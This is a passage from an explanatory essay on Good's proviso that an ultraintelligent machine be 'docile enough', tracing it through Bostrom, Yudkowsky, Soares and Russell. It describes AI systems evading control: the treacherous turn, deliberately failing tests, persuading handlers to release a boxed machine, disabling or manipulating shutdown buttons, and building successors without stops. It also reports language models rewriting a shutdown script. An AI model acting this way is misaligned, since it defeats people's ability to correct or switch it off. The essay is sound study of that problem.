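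Early in the story, the machine gives sensible-sounding advice about staffing and pay, and people lose control by taking it. Five years earlier, Good had counted on the machine's advice to keep it under control. Now he described how a machine could use advice to escape. He doesn't draw this comparison in the passages that lukeprog quotes, and the two ideas are consistent in principle, since the proviso was about a docile machine and this one isn't docile. But while it is still recommending operators, it might look the same from outside as a docile machine.

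Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", if possible, "just as we should with politicians". Voters judge politicians by their record and by what rivals and journalists find out, and they can vote them out. The comparison is uncomfortable because switching off a machine is roughly equivalent to voting out a politician, and Good had just described how people could lose the ability to switch it off. By writing "if possible", he also conceded that he had no method for observing a machine's motives.

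He then asked what would be lost if the machines took over and people died out. If machines can't be conscious, their society would be complex but nobody would be there to find it interesting, and he put its value at zero. He thought this was better than the many human societies in which most people lived in misery, because he considered the value of those societies negative. So Good did not regard extinction as the worst possible outcome, though he clearly wanted to avoid it.

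### Asking the machine about ethics

In 1982 Good was still offering reasons not to fear an ultraintelligent machine, though Barrat's book reports that late in life he came to suspect it would bring extinction rather than survival. In his paper *Ethical Machines*, Good argued that such a machine should be able to infer one or more consistent ethical systems from existing literature and work out what follows from them. He also divided the problem of an ethical machine into defining the principles and building a machine that obeys them.

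His own division limits the reassurance. Reading the literature might help a machine to define the principles, but it wouldn't make the machine obey them, just as a historian can work out a duelling society's code of honour in detail and never fight a duel. The literature might also yield more than one consistent system. Someone would then have to choose between them, and people who disagree about ethics would probably disagree about the choice too.

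Good knew that defining the principles was hard. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he wrote that after 2,500 years the philosophical problems were "nowhere near solution". He asked whether people had to solve them before they could design an adequate ethical machine, and answered that building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve them "cannot be ruled out". In the proviso, too, people build the machine first and then ask it for what they need. Good was right that this approach can't be ruled out, but it seems to need a machine that is already fairly well disposed, because the ethical views of a machine with bad motives would be a poor guide to improving those motives.

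### Why a good pupil might not stay docile

Good's picture of the machine as a child has some merit. Parents bring up decent people without having solved the problems of ethics or knowing how a brain works. Good argued similarly in the 1965 paper that designers wouldn't have to solve every problem of meaning in language, because a neural network might learn meanings through reward and penalty, much as a child does. If that works for meaning, it might work for good behaviour. Good did not make this further argument, but it is the most plausible link between his remarks on training and his proviso.

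The problem is that reinforcement depends on what the instructor notices and approves of. Suppose he marks 100 answers, and in five cases the true answer looks wrong to him. A pupil who always gives the true answer earns 95 rewards, while one who always gives the answer the instructor will like earns 100. Training by reward therefore favours learning what pleases the instructor over learning the subject, as sometimes happens with present AI systems. Both pupils would seem docile, the second slightly more so.

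This gets worse as the machine improves. Good expected it eventually to teach its instructor. By then the instructor could no longer mark its work reliably, and he would reward whatever persuaded him. Parents face a mild version of this problem when a teenager's homework becomes too hard for them, but they can turn to other teachers to check it, whereas an ultraintelligent machine by definition surpasses every human teacher.

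Upbringing also depends on what a child is born with. Good pointed out that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, and took this as a measure of how hard it would be to build an equally intelligent machine. The same evolution presumably gave babies their attachment to the people who look after them. A parent's attention works as a reward because the baby already wants it. A machine would want an instructor's attention only if its designers made it want this, and they would have to do so before the kind of teaching Good described could begin.

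Good might have replied that early lessons tend to last. In 1959 he took up the zoologist J. Z. Young's idea that young brains are more random and therefore more flexible, and that learning uses up the randomness. A machine that learned to take direction while it was still flexible might therefore stay docile. But Good also expected the machine to improve itself by acquiring new equipment. Unlike an adult human, who can't add new brain tissue, the machine might then become flexible again and reconsider what it had been taught.

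Even a good upbringing doesn't usually end in obedience. A medical student should do what the consultant says, but a doctor who still did so without question twenty years later would have learned badly. Children who are raised well tend to become adults who treat their parents kindly but ignore much of their advice. If raising a machine like a child worked as well as it does with people, the machine might well care about human beings, as Good wanted in 1959, but it would be less likely to keep taking instructions from people who knew far less than it did.

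## Bostrom: control has to be settled before the machine is superintelligent

Good expected people to bring up an ultraintelligent machine and then learn from it how to control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that would be too late, and that the machine's builders must limit what it can do, or shape its goals, before it becomes superintelligent.

### How Bostrom quotes Good

Bostrom (2003) wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that superintelligence "may be the last invention humans ever need to make". This is nearly Good's line, but with a cautious "may be" and without the proviso. Bostrom does not mention or cite Good, although he does cite Vinge's 1993 essay, which quotes the proviso. Leaving out the proviso is less misleading than it would be from an optimist, because Bostrom soon adds his own condition that the designers must give the machine the right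 aims at the start.

Eleven years later, Bostrom (2014) quoted Good by name in *Superintelligence* and included the proviso. He suggested that Good might have been the first to set out the essentials of an intelligence explosion. His quotation runs from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine to "under control" and leaves out Good's next two sentences, which are about science fiction.

Those two sentences would have supported Bostrom's next complaint, that the pioneers of AI thought machines would soon match people but mostly didn't consider that machines would then surpass them. If Good meant the explosion when he wrote that "this point" was seldom made, he was complaining about the same neglect while it was happening.

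Bostrom also complains that the pioneers mostly did not consider that their work might be dangerous, and did not even mention safety. He lists some exceptions in an endnote. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if people can't interfere with a fast machine once they have started it, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. The computer scientist Ed Fredkin expressed worries in an interview, Good was writing about the risks "by 1970", and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky was by 1984.

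Bostrom's date for Good is too late. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012, published under the name lukeprog), a timeline, traces the call for human-friendly goals to Good's 1959 lecture. The proviso that Bostrom had just quoted is from 1965. He may have thought that a single clause was too little to count as writing about the risks.

### A job for the designers

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might be able to stop anyone from interfering with it, so everything could depend on the top goal its designers had given it. He recommended that this goal be friendliness towards people, and probably towards many other sentient creatures. He did not expect confinement to be enough, because even a machine that could only exchange text with its handlers might persuade them to release it.

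Bostrom also gave a reason to expect a friendly machine to stay friendly. Suppose a machine's top goal is X and it could change that goal to Y. It would judge the change by whether doing so helps bring about X. With Y as its goal it would do less for X, so it keeps the goal it has. Bostrom compared this to friendship, since someone who tries to turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you isn't your friend.

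Good had no such argument for expecting docility to last, and his own learning rule implied that unused habits fade. But Bostrom's argument applies only to a machine with a clearly identified top goal. He concedes that people may not have one, and the vast neural network Good imagined, trained by reward and penalty, might not either. The argument also implies that mistakes would be permanent. If the designers carelessly give a machine the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, it will resist attempts to change that goal for the same reason that a friendly machine would stay friendly.

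Bostrom kept part of Good's plan. He thought people could leave many hard questions to a superintelligence, including what they had really meant by their own request, but that they could do this safely only after giving it a friendly goal. Under Good's proviso, people would consult the machine first, to learn how to keep it under control.

*Superintelligence* opens with a fable about this order. Some sparrows decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl as a helper. One sparrow suggests learning to tame owls first, but the leader replies that finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start with that. Bostrom dedicates the book to the sparrow who objected. But he also admits that the leader has a point, because the two or three sparrows who stay behind to work on taming find it very hard without an owl to practise on. People who followed Good's order would at least have a machine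 to study.

Bostrom defines the control problem as a special kind of principal–agent problem, which is economists' name for the difficulty of getting someone you appoint to act in your interest. Companies use background checks and audits to deal with disloyal employees. Bostrom argues that these won't work on a superintelligence, so its makers need new methods, and they must apply them successfully to the first superintelligence. It will be too late once the machine has a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for it to dominate the world.

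This argument doesn't quite establish Bostrom's deadline, because a machine could be superintelligent and still lack a decisive advantage, for instance if it is locked in a building and people can cut the power. Good's proviso could work until the machine gained that advantage, if people could trust what it told them. Bostrom doesn't count on this because a machine in that position would have a strong motive to seem trustworthy.

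The two texts also differ on how soon to build superintelligence. In 2003 Bostrom concluded that people should build it with great care but as soon as possible, because it could protect them from other dangers, such as war with advanced nanotechnology. This is close to Good's opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. By 2014 Bostrom thought people were not ready for superintelligence and would not be for a long time, and he compared them to children playing with a bomb.

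### Limiting what the machine can do or shaping what it wants

Bostrom divides methods of control into two classes. *Capability control* limits what the machine can do, and *motivation selection* shapes what it wants.

The simplest example of capability control is a box. The designers keep the machine off the internet, give it no robotic arms and let it communicate only through a text screen. Bostrom points out that a machine might still send radio signals by moving electrons around its own circuits in the right pattern, so the box also needs a metal mesh. The machine might also persuade or trick the people who read the screen into letting it out. The designers could restrict it to answering yes or no, but twenty such answers can distinguish only about a million possibilities, which is very little for explaining how to control an ultraintelligent machine, as Good's proviso requires. Any channel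 that can carry such an explanation also gives the machine room to persuade its readers.

For motivation selection, the designers might give the machine the goal of achieving what people would have wanted it to achieve if they had thought about the matter long and hard. The machine works out what that goal requires, so the designers don't have to write down all of human ethics. Bostrom calls this approach "indirect normativity" and notes that Good's 1982 paper on ethical machines foreshadowed some of it. The designers must also motivate the machine to follow whatever standard it arrives at.

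Good's rewards and penalties are motivation selection if they change what the machine wants. If the machine obeys only to get the next reward, they are what Bostrom calls an incentive method, a form of capability control. Bostrom describes a scheme in which a machine wants to receive secret strings of numbers, which its makers hand over one at a time and can quickly destroy if it rebels. The first string gives the machine 99 per cent of all the satisfaction it can ever have, the second gives it 99 per cent of what remains, and so on. Rebelling carries at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next string, while cooperating carries a risk of less than 1 per cent.

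The numbers favour cooperation. Even if rebellion were certain to secure every string after the next one, a rebel could expect at most

0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.9802

of its maximum satisfaction. A machine that cooperates, with a 99 per cent chance of each string as it comes due, can expect about 0.99. So it cooperates, without caring about people at all.

Bostrom sees several weaknesses in this scheme. The machine might doubt that its makers will keep rewarding it, and if it thinks they are unreliable enough, taking control of the rewards becomes the better option. The makers must also be able to tell whether the machine's actions are in their interest. Good's instructor would face the same difficulty once the pupil knew more than the instructor did.

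### Where Good's machine fits

When Good's machine tells people how to control it, it acts as what Bostrom calls an *oracle*, a system that answers questions. Good used the word in 1962.

Bostrom argues that the safety of an oracle, a machine that only answers questions, depends on its goal. Suppose its only goal is to answer every question as accurately as possible, and someone asks it whether the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is true. It might turn the whole solar system, including the people who asked, into computers to work on the problem. It would also have a reason to make sure people asked it only easy questions.

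Bostrom's remedy is *domesticity*, which means giving the machine modest aims. A domestic oracle would aim to answer correctly without manipulating anyone, and otherwise to affect the world as little as possible. Domesticity is the closest thing in his scheme to Good's docility, and he thinks it is easier to specify than a complete set of human values. The designers would still need a way to measure the machine's effects that matched people's sense of which effects are large and which are small.

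A domestic oracle could satisfy the proviso, but it fits the rest of Good's argument less well. Good wanted the machine to set off an intelligence explosion and take over all inventing, which is not a modest aim. Perhaps it could do this just by answering questions, with people building whatever it designed. But one of those designs would be for a better machine, and people would have to make sure that machine was domestic too.

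Bostrom also recommends combining the two classes of method, so that the machine can't get out of its box and wouldn't want to if it could. If each safeguard has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is only 1 per cent. Good's proviso loses this benefit because the machine itself supplies the method of control. If the machine isn't really docile, its advice about control is probably bad as well, so the chance that both safeguards fail is close to 10 per cent.

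### The treacherous turn

People could try to find out whether a machine is docile by watching it in a closed test environment and releasing it only if it behaves well. Bostrom's main objection to this is the *treacherous turn*, in which a machine cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to prevail. In the simplest case, it happens like this:

1. A machine has aims that its makers would reject if they knew about them.
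2. While it is weak, its makers can switch it off or change its aims.
3. The machine works out that it will achieve more if they trust it, so it behaves well.
4. As it gets cleverer, it gets better at behaving well, and its makers become more confident.
5. They give it more freedom and power.
6. Once nobody can stop it, it pursues its own aims, without warning.

Good behaviour is weak evidence of good aims because a machine with bad aims would behave well too. Suppose testers initially think a machine is equally likely to have good or bad aims, and that a machine with good aims passes every test. If a machine with bad aims had a 90 per cent chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of passing fifty, so a perfect record would justify more than 99 per cent confidence that the aims were good. But if a machine with bad aims passes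 every test because it knows what the testers want to see, their confidence should stay at 50 per cent however many tests the machine passes.

Testing how clever the machine is doesn't avoid the problem. Bostrom suggests that a machine might deliberately fail some of the harder tests to avoid alarming anyone before it is ready. If it expected its makers to build another machine with similar aims, it could even deliberately break down in a way that led them to trust the next one more.

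Good's 1970 story about the machine that chose its own operators follows much the same pattern. Bostrom adds a general reason to expect this of machines with very different goals. Whether a machine's goal is to make paperclips or calculate the digits of pi, it will make more progress if nobody switches it off first.

### What the argument needs

The simplest version requires the machine to have lasting goals. A machine that cares only about its present answer gains nothing by waiting, and one that expects training to change its goals next week has little reason to wait. In 2003 Bostrom explained why a machine would *try* to keep its goals, but it may fail while it is still weak.

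The machine also needs the foresight to work out that people would respond to bad behaviour by shutting it down or retraining it, and to good behaviour by giving it more freedom. A chess program doesn't plan around its programmers' reactions, so its record in earlier games is a good guide to its next one.

The machine also needs to know, or at least suspect, that people are testing it. Researchers now try to measure this awareness in language models. The machine doesn't have to recognise every test, because a cautious machine can behave well whenever it is unsure. But caution can also make the turn less likely. Bostrom suggests planting false opportunities, such as an internet socket that is really connected to a shutdown switch. A machine that could never rule out such a trap might never take a real opportunity. He also considers a machine that behaves well indefinitely because it suspects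 that its whole world is a simulation, though he thinks this would mainly restrain machines with modest goals.

A treacherous turn can happen without deceit. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and charming and earning money, so it does those things sincerely. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Until that point it has nothing to hide, and examining its intentions would show only a wish to please. A machine may also cooperate because it benefits from doing so. The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* points out that a weak agent may prefer to trade with others and later become able to take what it wants by force.

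These versions are worse for Good's proviso than the deceitful one, because a weak machine could truthfully tell an instructor that it was willing to take direction and later become unwilling.

Bostrom adds that even a friendly machine might plan to escape. If it wanted to help people and was confident in its own judgement, it might decide that letting them shut it down would be a mistake, since they would perhaps build something worse. Good aims therefore don't guarantee docility, which is why Yudkowsky treats corrigibility, a machine's acceptance of correction, as a separate problem.

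### Would people see failed attempts first?

The best objection to the treacherous turn is that machines don't suddenly become expert deceivers. A child who has just discovered lying usually does it badly. If machines improve gradually, some will be clever enough to try deceiving people but not clever enough to succeed. People would catch them and learn what to look for long before any machine could succeed.

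Bostrom partly accepts this. He recommends tripwires, automatic checks that shut a machine down when they detect something suspicious. The most ambitious would look inside the machine for the "vulnerable moment" when it first intends to hide what it wants. Good's machine would be a neural network, and Bostrom warns that this method may not work on some neural networks because their internal states don't necessarily correspond to human concepts.

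There may also be little time to catch an AI that deceives clumsily. In 2003 Bostrom thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. If it takes years, the objection is much stronger.

Even with plenty of time, people have to respond to warnings sensibly. Bostrom tells a story in which driverless vehicles and military drones cause accidents through poor judgement, and the accidents become less frequent as engineers make the machines cleverer. People conclude that cleverer machines are safer, which is true up to that point. They might then mistake a machine's clumsy attempt at deception for another fault that the next version will fix. Bostrom also worries that impatient developers would change the machine just enough to stop the tripwire going off, then switch it back on.

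Suppose a project builds 100 machines, 50 of which have bad aims, and testing exposes 45 of those. If the project scraps those 45, about 9 per cent of the remaining machines (5 of 55) have bad aims, down from 50 per cent. If it instead retrains the 45 until they pass, and this corrects the aims of 30 but only teaches the other 15 to hide theirs, then all 100 machines look docile but 20 still have bad aims, including the 5 that testing missed.

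So the objection shows that a treacherous turn need not come as a complete surprise, because with gradual development people would probably see some failed attempts. But those attempts offer protection only if people find out why each one happened and whether their remedy removed the bad aim or only its signs. The sponsor's machine would provide no failed attempts to learn from, because it has no reason to deceive anyone until it thinks of the electrodes.

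## Yudkowsky: obedience is hard to specify and hard to keep

Eliezer Yudkowsky adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but replaced the proviso with his own condition, that the machine must have the right goals. Later he worked with colleagues on a property much closer to docility.

### What Yudkowsky quoted

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quoted Good's paragraph on the first page but ended it with a full stop after "ever make", leaving out the condition that the machine be "docile enough". In a footnote five pages later, he wrote that whether it is good or bad for an AI to gain great power depends strictly on the AI's goals, which may depend in turn on whether its programmers have solved the problem of "Friendly AI". He did not mention there that Good had also set a condition.

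Yudkowsky cites Good more briefly elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, drafted in 2006 and published as a book chapter in 2008, cites him for the idea that an AI might gain intelligence very fast by improving itself. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, written with Bostrom, credits Good with the "classic hypothesis concerning superintelligence" but mentions neither the last invention nor the proviso.

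The omission is odd, because the proviso guards against a mistake that Yudkowsky himself calls the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" in the 2006 draft. Somebody notices that a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities and concludes that the future will be full of them, without asking whether the superintelligence would want to make any. Without the proviso, Good's argument contains the same mistake.

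Yudkowsky uses "Friendly AI" both for an AI whose makers have chosen its motives and for the knowledge they would need to build one. Such an AI is closer to the machine Good wanted in 1959, which would aim to serve human beings, than to a machine that takes direction.

### Why not just restrain it or bring it up well?

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky compares an intelligence explosion with the first artificial nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks built in Chicago in 1942. The physicist Enrico Fermi controlled it with rods that absorbed neutrons. His team pulled one rod out a few inches at a time until the reaction became self-sustaining. The reaction then doubled every two minutes, and the team shut it down after 28 minutes.

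Fermi could do this because he understood uranium and neutrons, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody understands intelligence nearly as well. An AI with a goal might also treat a restriction as an obstacle and look for a way round it, as a company does with an expensive regulation, whereas uranium doesn't resist a control rod. Yudkowsky therefore expects restraining or punishing a rapidly improving AI to fail in the long run. Good's method of training relied on rewards and penalties, and penalties only work while somebody can still impose them.

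Good also hoped that the machine would respond to teaching as a child does. Yudkowsky thinks people expect humanlike behaviour from machines without noticing it. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, who told people stories about a computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. When people retold the stories or answered questions about them, they often treated the computer as if it could be in only one place at a time. Someone who calls a machine "docile" may similarly be picturing a human pupil.

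### An instruction is not the wish behind it

Even a machine that does exactly what people ask may not do what they want. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs and keeps the ones that score best, to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One of the resulting designs met the request by using the tracks on a circuit board as a radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers, instead of generating its own.

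In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues use this case to show how unforeseen solutions arise, and they expect more capable systems to find far more of them. They also imagine an AI whose goal is to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction. Its programmers assume that if it does something alarming, they can tell it they are dissatisfied. The AI investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it resists when the programmers try to switch it off, because it couldn't give people the drugs if it were off.

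Yudkowsky argues that human values such as happiness, freedom and justice don't reduce to one another, so any short principle will leave some of them out.

Telling the machine to obey doesn't avoid the difficulty, because "obey" is also an instruction. A machine whose goal is to carry out as many orders as possible has a reason to get its operator to give thousands of easy ones. People want the machine to do what they mean. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky calls writing software that does this a major technical challenge.

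### Understanding without caring

Yudkowsky accepts that an ultraintelligent machine would know what people meant, since by Good's definition it could work this out better than anyone. He denies that this makes the machine safe, because it could know what somebody wants without wanting to do it.

He often compares this with evolution. Natural selection gave people sexual desire because that desire led their ancestors to have children. People who learn this still care about what they cared about before, and they don't conclude that using contraception was a mistake.

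The same could happen if programmers accidentally gave a machine a different goal from the one they intended. When the machine discovers the mistake, it has the same reason to keep its goal as Bostrom's paperclip maker. Soares and colleagues point out that it then has a reason to deceive the programmers about its goal, in case they try to change it. So the machine's understanding could make the mistake harder to correct. People also can't use that understanding to choose the machine's initial goals, because they have to choose them before the machine is finished.

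### Goals that last

The futurist Ray Kurzweil argued in 2005 that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control", because an intelligent machine could easily get past any barrier. Bostrom and Yudkowsky reply that a machine able to rewrite its own goals would not necessarily do so, just as Gandhi would not knowingly have taken a pill that made him want to kill people. Bostrom had made much the same argument in 2003.

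A machine might still change its goals by accident while redesigning itself. In 2006 Yudkowsky suggested borrowing a method from engineers who design computer chips with 155 million transistors. An engineer guides one program through a mathematical proof that the chip will work, and a simpler program checks every step, so a proof of ten billion steps can be as reliable as a proof of ten. If a machine could prove that each redesign preserved its goals, the small risks that build up over a hundred redesigns would almost disappear.

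But a proof needs an exact statement of what to preserve, and nobody has one for docility. The method would also preserve a mistaken goal as reliably as a good one. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine that Archimedes had built a long-lasting machine with the fixed moral code of ancient Greece. Because that code accepted slavery, the machine's stability would have been a disaster. People who suspect errors in their own morality need a way to correct a machine after they have built it.

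### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call a machine *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. At a minimum, it should:

- tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off;
- not manipulate or deceive them;
- repair safety measures that break, or at least tell the programmers about them;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new machines it makes.

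A machine that reports a broken shutdown button does part of what Good asked for, because it helps people keep it under control. Corrigibility also covers the machine's successors, the point on which Good's wording was weakest.

Soares and colleagues object to the obvious way of making a machine corrigible, which is to add penalties for deceiving people and for blocking its shutdown button. They argue that the machine would still have a reason to mislead its programmers, so it would search for a way to do it that didn't fit the definition of deception. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They also doubt that it would be enough to make the machine uncertain about its goal, an approach Russell later developed.

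They then study a much simpler problem, a machine with a shutdown button. First the machine acts. Then the programmers either press the button or don't, and the machine sees which. Then it acts again. It has a normal goal, which is the programmers' first and possibly mistaken attempt to say what they want, and a shutdown goal, which takes over if they press the button. A good design has to meet five conditions:

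1. If someone presses the button, the machine shuts down.
2. The machine has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. The machine has no reason to press it or get someone else to.
4. The machine has a reason to build other machines only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the machine pursues its normal goal.

Suppose the normal goal is worth 10 to the machine if it carries on working, and the shutdown goal is worth 4 if it shuts down when told. Ignoring the button once someone has pressed it is worth 0. The machine will obey the button, because 4 is more than 0, but it would much rather nobody pressed it. If there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will, leaving the button alone is worth an average of

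0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

If the machine can disable the button first, at a cost of 1, it gets 9 for certain. So it disables the button.

Making shutdown more attractive can cause the opposite problem. If shutting down were worth 15, the machine would want someone to press the button. If it couldn't reach the button itself, it might do something harmful on purpose so that the programmers would press it.

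### Paying the machine not to care

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, had already proposed a solution in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The AI would respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it would have no reason to prevent it.

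In the button example, this means compensating the machine for what it loses by shutting down. The compensation is the value of the normal goal if nobody presses the button minus the value of the shutdown goal if somebody does, or 10 − 4 = 6. The machine receives this compensation whenever someone presses the button, whatever it does next.

| What happens | Value before compensation | Value after compensation |
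| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody presses the button | 10 | 10 |
| Someone presses it and the machine shuts down | 4 | 10 |
| Someone presses it and the machine ignores it | 0 | 6 |

The machine still shuts down when someone presses the button, because 10 is more than 6. But now it gains nothing by preventing or causing a shutdown. Disabling the button would still lower its total by 1, from 10 to 9, so it leaves the button alone and keeps working.

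Soares and colleagues recalculate the compensation for each possible first action. Otherwise, a machine that won the lottery would have more to lose from shutting down and would stop being indifferent. The machine then obeys the button, which meets the first condition, and otherwise pursues its normal goal, which meets the fifth. It also won't give up anything merely to change the chance that someone presses the button.

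### Where indifference fails

The design completely fails the condition about other machines. Suppose the machine is writing software for cranes on a building site. Making the cranes stop when someone presses the button takes a little extra work, which lowers the value of the normal goal from 10 to 9.9. If the machine does this work, its expected value is 9.9 whether or not anyone presses the button.

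If the machine doesn't include a stop for the cranes, they will keep swinging after it has shut down, and the shutdown goal will be worth, say, minus 100. The compensation then rises to 110, so the machine still gets 10. It therefore leaves out the stop to save a tenth of a point, and it would do the same however much damage the cranes might cause.

In an intelligence explosion, the first machine could shut down whenever its shutdown button was pressed and still build a successor without one, just because the button was slightly inconvenient.

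The two conditions about preventing and causing a press also fail, because the machine can gain by making the press depend on chance. Suppose the normal goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. A machine that just watches the coin expects 5. If it instead builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the value of the normal goal when nobody presses the button is 10. The compensation is based on that value, so the machine also gets 10 when the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button. It builds the arm because it then expects 10 instead of 5.

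If someone else had built an arm that pressed the button on heads, the machine would have a reason to remove it. Soares and colleagues worry that a machine might likewise have a reason to change its programmers if it expected them to shut it down just when things were going well by its own standard.

They think that a different way of reasoning about the effects of actions might fix the problem with the coin. The one with the cranes looks harder, because it comes from the compensation itself. Telling the machine to preserve its shutdown behaviour above everything else wouldn't work either, since it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. It is also hard to say what shutting down means for a machine that is halfway through constructing a building. Stopping every crane at once could injure people, and dismantling the building safely might keep part of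 the machine running for days.

Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends building a machine whose goal is to be shut down, which the 2015 paper treats as a danger. If the machine learned to escape human control, it would use that ability to switch itself off, and nobody would get hurt. Goldstein argues that the risk of it manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious. But a machine that can reach its own off button will press it at once, and Good needed one that would stay on long enough to explain how to control it. Its makers would have to keep the button out of its reach until it had done so, and during that time it would have the most reason to manipulate them.

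### Do trained machines obey more easily?

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* presents these results as straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility, which means always picking the action with the highest average score. A critic can accept the reasoning and still doubt that real machines work this way. Developers train a language model to predict text and then to give answers that people approve of, rather than writing a goal into it, and the result may have no single score that it tries to maximise. Soares and colleagues allowed that a solution might mean abandoning the utility framework, though they didn't know what would replace it.

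Yudkowsky warned that an AI meant to make people happy might be satisfied with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, an early critic, objected that nobody should assume the AI couldn't draw distinctions that people find easy. Yudkowsky quotes this reply in *Magical Categories*.

Yudkowsky can answer that a machine may be able to make a distinction that has no bearing on its goal. This is a good answer if the machine gets its goal first and learns what people meant later. It is less convincing for a language model, which learns a great deal about what people mean before its developers train it to follow instructions, so the training can build on that understanding. When someone asks a present-day model to shorten an email, it doesn't delete all the text. Neural networks have turned out to be much better at picking up intended meanings than Yudkowsky's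 examples would suggest. In 2006 he compared early hopes for them with alchemy.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares replied to this kind of optimism in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that training rewards behaviour and can leave a machine with motives that nobody chose. Evolution similarly left people with a taste for sweetness, which they now satisfy with sweeteners that contain almost no calories. The philosopher William MacAskill, reviewing the book that year, objected that evolution had no aim of producing creatures that would keep pursuing its "goal" in new surroundings. AI developers are trying to do the equivalent, he argued, and they can test a system in many situations and change its training when something goes wrong.

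MacAskill's objection seriously weakens the comparison with evolution, but it depends on tests that could catch a treacherous turn in advance. The evidence on shutdown is also less encouraging than the evidence on understanding instructions. In 2025 Palisade Research gave language models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models altered the shutdown script so they could carry on, in some runs even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

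Perhaps these models' training had rewarded finishing tasks more consistently than stopping when told, and they had no fear of being switched off. But a system trained that way could also leave the stop out of the cranes' software, even without a single fixed goal or any wish to deceive anyone.

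## Russell: a machine that defers because it is unsure what people want

Soares, Yudkowsky and their co-authors tried to make a machine accept a shutdown button by compensating it for what it would lose, but at best they got a machine that was indifferent to the button. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks a machine can have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone, provided its only aim is to give people what they want and it is unsure what that is. Somebody reaching for the switch then gives it useful information about what people want.

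### How Russell quotes Good

Russell wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. The first edition (1995) ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which reached no firm conclusions. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) recalls that by 2013 he thought the question was possibly the most important one facing humanity.

The textbook's third edition quotes Good's paragraph with the proviso, as the extracts in the blog post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* show. Russell and Norvig write that an AI system might be riskier than ordinary software because it might misjudge the situation, it might have the wrong goal, or its learning might turn it into something nobody intended. They consider the last danger the most serious and quote Good to illustrate it. They then go straight on to Vinge's name for the explosion,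 the "technological singularity", without discussing docility. One reader commented under the post that he had never noticed the proviso in other quotations of the passage, and listed three web pages that left it out, including Wikipedia's.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell again includes the proviso when he quotes Good, and he keeps Good's remark that "this point" is seldom made outside science fiction. He adds that the paragraph is a staple of discussions of superintelligence, "although the caveats at the end are usually left out". He gives no count, but examples are easy to find. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, omits the proviso by ending Good's sentence with a full stop after "ever make".

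Russell introduces the quotation by saying that Good "worries about losing control", so he treats the proviso as a warning. This is a generous reading of one clause, but he draws more from the passage than most people who quote it. He argues that a machine able to improve itself probably would, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with better hardware and software. He accepts that the improvements might peter out. If they continue, and people can't yet control machines only slightly cleverer than themselves, he thinks people will have no time left to learn how.

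Later in the book, Russell says that the task is fortunately not to take a highly intelligent machine and work out how to control it. If it were, "we would be toast". He doesn't apply this to Good, but it rules out the order of events that the proviso suggests, in which people build the machine first and then learn how to control it. Good could reply that the machine would help them do so. With his proposal, Russell tries to explain what would make a machine want to help.

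### Three principles

Russell blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it pursues that objective as well as it can. A machine that is certain of its objective has no reason to listen to anybody who shouts at it to stop. He proposes three principles instead, which he addresses to designers and doesn't intend as laws for the machine to follow:

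1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean everything a person cares about, however far in the future. If you could watch two films, each showing in full a life you might lead, the life you would choose is the one you prefer. The machine values its own survival only where its survival is useful to people.

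A robot can learn people's preferences without adopting them. If it watches Russell in the morning, it should learn that he wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself. It also shouldn't copy bad behaviour. If an official takes bribes to pay for his children's education, the robot should learn that he wants his children to do well, and look for a way to help that doesn't harm anyone else.

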